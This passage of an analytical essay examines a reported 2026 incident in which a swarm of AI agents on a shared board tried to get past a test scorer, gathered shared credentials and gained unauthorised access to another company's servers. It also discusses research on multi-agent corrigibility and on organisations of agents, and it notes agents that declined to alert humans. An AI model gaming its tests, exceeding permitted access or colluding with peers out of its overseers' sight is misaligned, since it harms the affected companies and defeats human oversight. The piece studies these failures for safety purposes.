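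None of the labels distinguishes wanting to pass from wanting every agent to pass. Information about the scorer would have helped with both aims, so the 97 could all have been selfish or all devoted to the board. Wanting a solution to one's own task looks more like a private aim, since the solution helps only agents with the same task. But the label for such solutions also covers other agents' records, which many agents probably wanted for clues about the scorer.

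The labels are also unreliable, because the investigators never checked them closely and outsiders can't redo the work without OpenAI's transcripts. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) concludes that the direction of any bias in the investigators' account is uncertain. A sympathetic analyst might have added a kind motive that wasn't there, and might also have missed agents that routinely helped others without writing down why.

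The hour also came before the afternoon, when coordinators were dividing up the attack, so the figure of 25 for assignments may be too low for the attack as a whole. It may also miss agents that had no definite motive. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra says that many agents joined without thinking about why the attack would be useful, except that the board was working on it and it might help the collective.

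### A shared need, a habit or a group goal

When the residents of a street campaign for a bypass, each may only want less traffic outside their own house. In that case, the campaign's aim is a sum of similar goals, and residents will drop out when they move away. But some may come to care about the campaign itself and keep working on it after they move. The campaign might even have an aim of its own, which its committee and rules would sustain after most members had lost interest.

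Most of what happened in July is consistent with the agents pursuing similar individual goals, since nearly all the agents on the board were stuck and believed in the same imaginary check. They worked on the problem for days after finding a flag that would have passed, but they thought the flag was useless. They still had their original reason to continue, so their persistence doesn't show that the project had become an end in itself.

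There is some evidence that helping the collective, at first a means for agents to finish their own tasks, became an end in itself. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and sought access that might help the collective. An agent that has spent two days on a shared tool may no longer consider what the tool is for. But this can't explain why most of the agents joined the attack, because they had little time to lose sight of their own tasks. According to Cotra, the majority seem to have started running only recently, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents arriving during the attack joined it very quickly.

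We could tell these explanations apart by assuring an agent that it had already passed and seeing whether it kept working. An agent that had joined only to pass should stop, while one that had adopted the project as its own goal, or wanted to help the others, should continue. Nobody gave the July agents such an assurance, but a few had solved their tasks, which put them in nearly the same position.

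### Agents that had already solved their tasks

Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent called c03220 suggested that agents could work out the flag for any task. This was a guess until another agent, V8SAME, which Cotra says had solved its task legitimately, checked the method against its own flag.

V8SAME had no obvious need for the board's help, so its wish to pass doesn't explain why it did this. But it probably gave up very little, because it had already obtained the flag in the intended way and had no reason to fear being poisoned.

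V8SAME may have helped without joining a cause, like a student who finishes an exam early and whispers an answer to a neighbour. The evidence for a group goal would be better if agents like V8SAME had stayed for days, taken assignments and worked on problems they didn't face themselves. Cotra says that a number of agents with solvable tasks were on the board, but she gives no count and doesn't say how long they went on helping.

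These agents rule out the simple explanation that every agent on the board was working only for its own score. They don't show that the swarm wanted something its members didn't, because each of these agents could have wanted its peers to pass.

### Work that helped nobody in particular

Wijk and colleagues don't know whether or how the agents used the administrator access they gained on 13 July. The motive labels show the same interest in general resources, since 66 of the 100 agents wanted infrastructure or credentials that others could share.

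Access to more machines is useful for almost any aim, so the fact that no particular agent needed the credentials doesn't show that agents collected them for the swarm. An agent may have wanted them for itself later, for its peers, or because training had rewarded gaining access.

Some agents may have had no clear aim. Wijk and colleagues write that agents often couldn't explain how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share. On the podcast, Patel compares them to people who come across a riot and decide to help overturn a bus. If that is right, the shared project had a purpose for the agents that organised it but hardly any for some of those that did the work.

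The published evidence can be explained without a goal that belonged only to the swarm, because the members' similar needs, willingness to help and readiness to join in can account for the project. Even without a separate goal, a group can behave very differently from its members and may become more dangerous than they are.

### Whether swarms become more ambitious

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Its argument has three parts: formation, drift and selection.

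Agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others and form a swarm. Such goals take more computing power, skill and access than modest ones, so an agent is less likely to achieve them alone. The Foundation notes that the July agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck. It expects that as AI systems improve, the agents with the most ambitious goals will get stuck most often.

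The July agents were stuck for a different reason. Many of their tasks were impossible, so more capable agents would have failed at them too. The case supports the idea that agents in need form swarms, but that need can come from badly designed tests as well as from ambition.

Goals drift inside a swarm. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, those with more ambitious ones will want more influence and will try harder to spread them. The Foundation calls this part of its claim more speculative and says that July gives "mixed evidence" for the claim as a whole, because the swarm kept to the unambitious goal of getting the answers to its tests. The agents actually had the answers and wanted to get past the scorer, but that goal was no more ambitious.

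The agents' methods did become more ambitious, going from exchanging tips to breaking into another company. A person who borrows money to pay the rent and later robs a bank for the same reason still has a modest goal, but is much more dangerous. If swarms drift in this way, the harm they do could grow while their goals stay modest.

If developers or accidents keep destroying swarms, selection should leave the most persistent and best hidden ones. The Foundation's example is that OpenAI cleared an early board without noticing it, and the agents later set up another. But nothing on the old board survived for selection to favour. The founder of the main July board also didn't know about the slightly earlier one, so probably only the model's habit of looking for other agents persisted.

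The Foundation also suggests that accounts of the incident will end up in future models' training data, which could make swarms more likely, though it doesn't expect a large effect. If swarms kept forming, and only records of the successful ones reached later models, the process would look much more like selection.

### Members that accept correction in a group that doesn't

AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of corrigible agents is not necessarily corrigible. In the paper's model, each agent can act immediately, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The human knows what each option is worth but sometimes chooses badly.

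In one example, two agents, A and B, work for the same company and each controls an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, A's gets 40 per cent of the budget and B's gets 60. Each agent wants to maximise the company's profit, but thinks its own campaign will make money and the other's will lose it. The table shows the profit each agent expects.

| A's choice | B's choice | Profit A expects | Profit B expects |
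|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Switches off | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Acts | Switches off | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| Waits | Waits | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Acts | Waits | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Waits | Acts | −0.18 | 0.39 |
| Acts | Acts | −0.10 | 0.10 |

If B is switched off, A prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. The same is true of B if A is switched off, so each agent accepts correction when it is alone. But if B is waiting, A does better by acting, because the human might otherwise run only B's campaign. Once A acts, B expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. They end up overriding the human, although each would expect more profit if both waited.

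The general rule for a single agent is that it waits when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*)

*μ* is the gain the agent expects from acting, *σ* is how unsure it is, and *β* measures how error-prone the human is. In the example *σ* and *β* are both 1, so the limit is 0.5, and an agent that expects 0.48 only just waits. When B's campaign is already running, A's choice only moves 40 per cent of the budget from B's campaign to its own. A expects to gain 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48), or about 0.38. Its uncertainty also shrinks, which lowers the limit to 0.16, so A no longer waits.

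Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the effects of their actions simply add up. In that case, what one agent does makes no difference to whether another should wait. A small departure from this condition can break the result. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from acting alone waits, but if acting alongside another agent brings a bonus of 0.15, it expects 0.55 and stops waiting.

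In July, the effects weren't additive, because one successful method could have helped everyone. But the model covers two agents that choose at the same time without talking, whereas the July agents talked constantly and had no human waiting to approve their plans. The model therefore shows that such a failure is possible, but it doesn't explain what happened on the board.

An earlier version of the paper has an example closer to what happened in July. Two countries' cyber-defence systems each score 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. A system that waits while the other acts scores 2, so each will act if it expects the other to. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do. The July agent that noted "peers doing it" before continuing the attack may have reasoned similarly, though it could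 also have been looking for an excuse.

The advertising agents have the same profit goal and differ only in how they pursue it. A group can behave differently from its members without having different aims, so if the pair overrode the human, we would be wrong to infer that it had a rebellious goal that neither agent had alone.

### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. Organisations of agents were better than single agents at meeting business goals, but worse at following their ethical rules.

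Shen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that an agent given a small part of a job thinks only about that part and loses sight of ethical limits on the whole. The second is that well-behaved agents fail to correct badly behaved ones. Both can happen without the organisation having an unethical goal.

The first reason explains little about July, because many agents saw that the attack broke the rules. The second fits better. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, but none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Cotra points out that the agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, which meant telling the agents that were causing the problem.

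Hackers can hide an operation by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to split up its work this way and gave the tasks to other Claude agents, which together carried out the operation. The goal belonged to the hackers, so there is no need to attribute one to the swarm.

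### When new members arrive

The bypass campaign shows why it matters whose goal the project was. If the residents only want quieter homes, the campaign should end when people who don't mind traffic replace them, but if the campaign has its own aim, the newcomers should continue it.

Events after 13 July, the last day that Wijk and colleagues investigated, provide a partial test of this. Cotra says that, according to OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model found the old board and built on the work there. On 19 July, they swapped in altered targets, which the earlier agents had tried and failed to do. Cotra guesses that they got the idea from the old messages.

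The project seems to have outlasted nearly everyone who had worked on it, and even the model that most of them ran on. A group goal would explain this, but so would newcomers who also wanted to pass and found useful notes.

To tell the difference, someone could show the old board to agents with easy tasks. If they ignored the project, it had depended on agents that needed it. If they took it up without being asked, it would look more like a goal that could be passed on through the board's records. If they joined only when a message told them to, that would suggest they were following instructions.

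### Testing agents one at a time

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation found only two exceptions in the reports developers publish with their models. One was a set of basic tests of what groups of agents could do, in Anthropic's report on Opus 5. The other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

A test of one agent could have revealed part of the July problem. The Foundation thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and a developer can check for cheating in a single run. But an agent running alone can't sacrifice itself for peers, follow a recruiter, or be reassured that others are breaking the same rule.

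The gap widens as the number of agents grows. Suppose one agent in a thousand would try something dangerous. A developer that tests 100 single agents has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. In a swarm of 1,200 agents that act independently, the chance that at least one tries it is about 70 per cent, and that agent can then tell the rest. In July a single agent, 38148c, found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone.

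The remedy depends on why the group behaves worse. The Foundation suggests that contact with the swarm may have made each agent worse, or that we could treat the swarm itself as an agent worse than its members. If contact was the problem, developers could train agents to resist bad ideas from their peers and test this by sending one agent messages from an invented swarm. If the problem is how the agents' actions combine, as in the advertising example, developers would have to test whole groups and change how the agents can affect one another.

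### Who is responsible

OpenAI made the decisions that brought the agents together, regardless of whether their shared project was a group goal or each agent had a similar goal of its own. It trained the research model for persistence and collaboration. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI also deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

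OpenAI also had some warning. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June, and that heavy use by agents caused the service to fail on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the weakness and approved a restart on 7 July. On the podcast, Patel says the people who responded apparently didn't know the agents had built a large message board there. How much blame OpenAI deserves therefore depends partly on whether it should have looked more closely at what the agents were doing before it started tens of thousands more.

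ExploitGym played a smaller part. Its unintentionally impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, but not a way to reach other agents or another company's servers.

Holding the swarm responsible would achieve very little. A company that causes harm still exists afterward and can pay for the damage and change its rules. The July swarm had no money, and many of its members had stopped running before Hugging Face shut out the rest.
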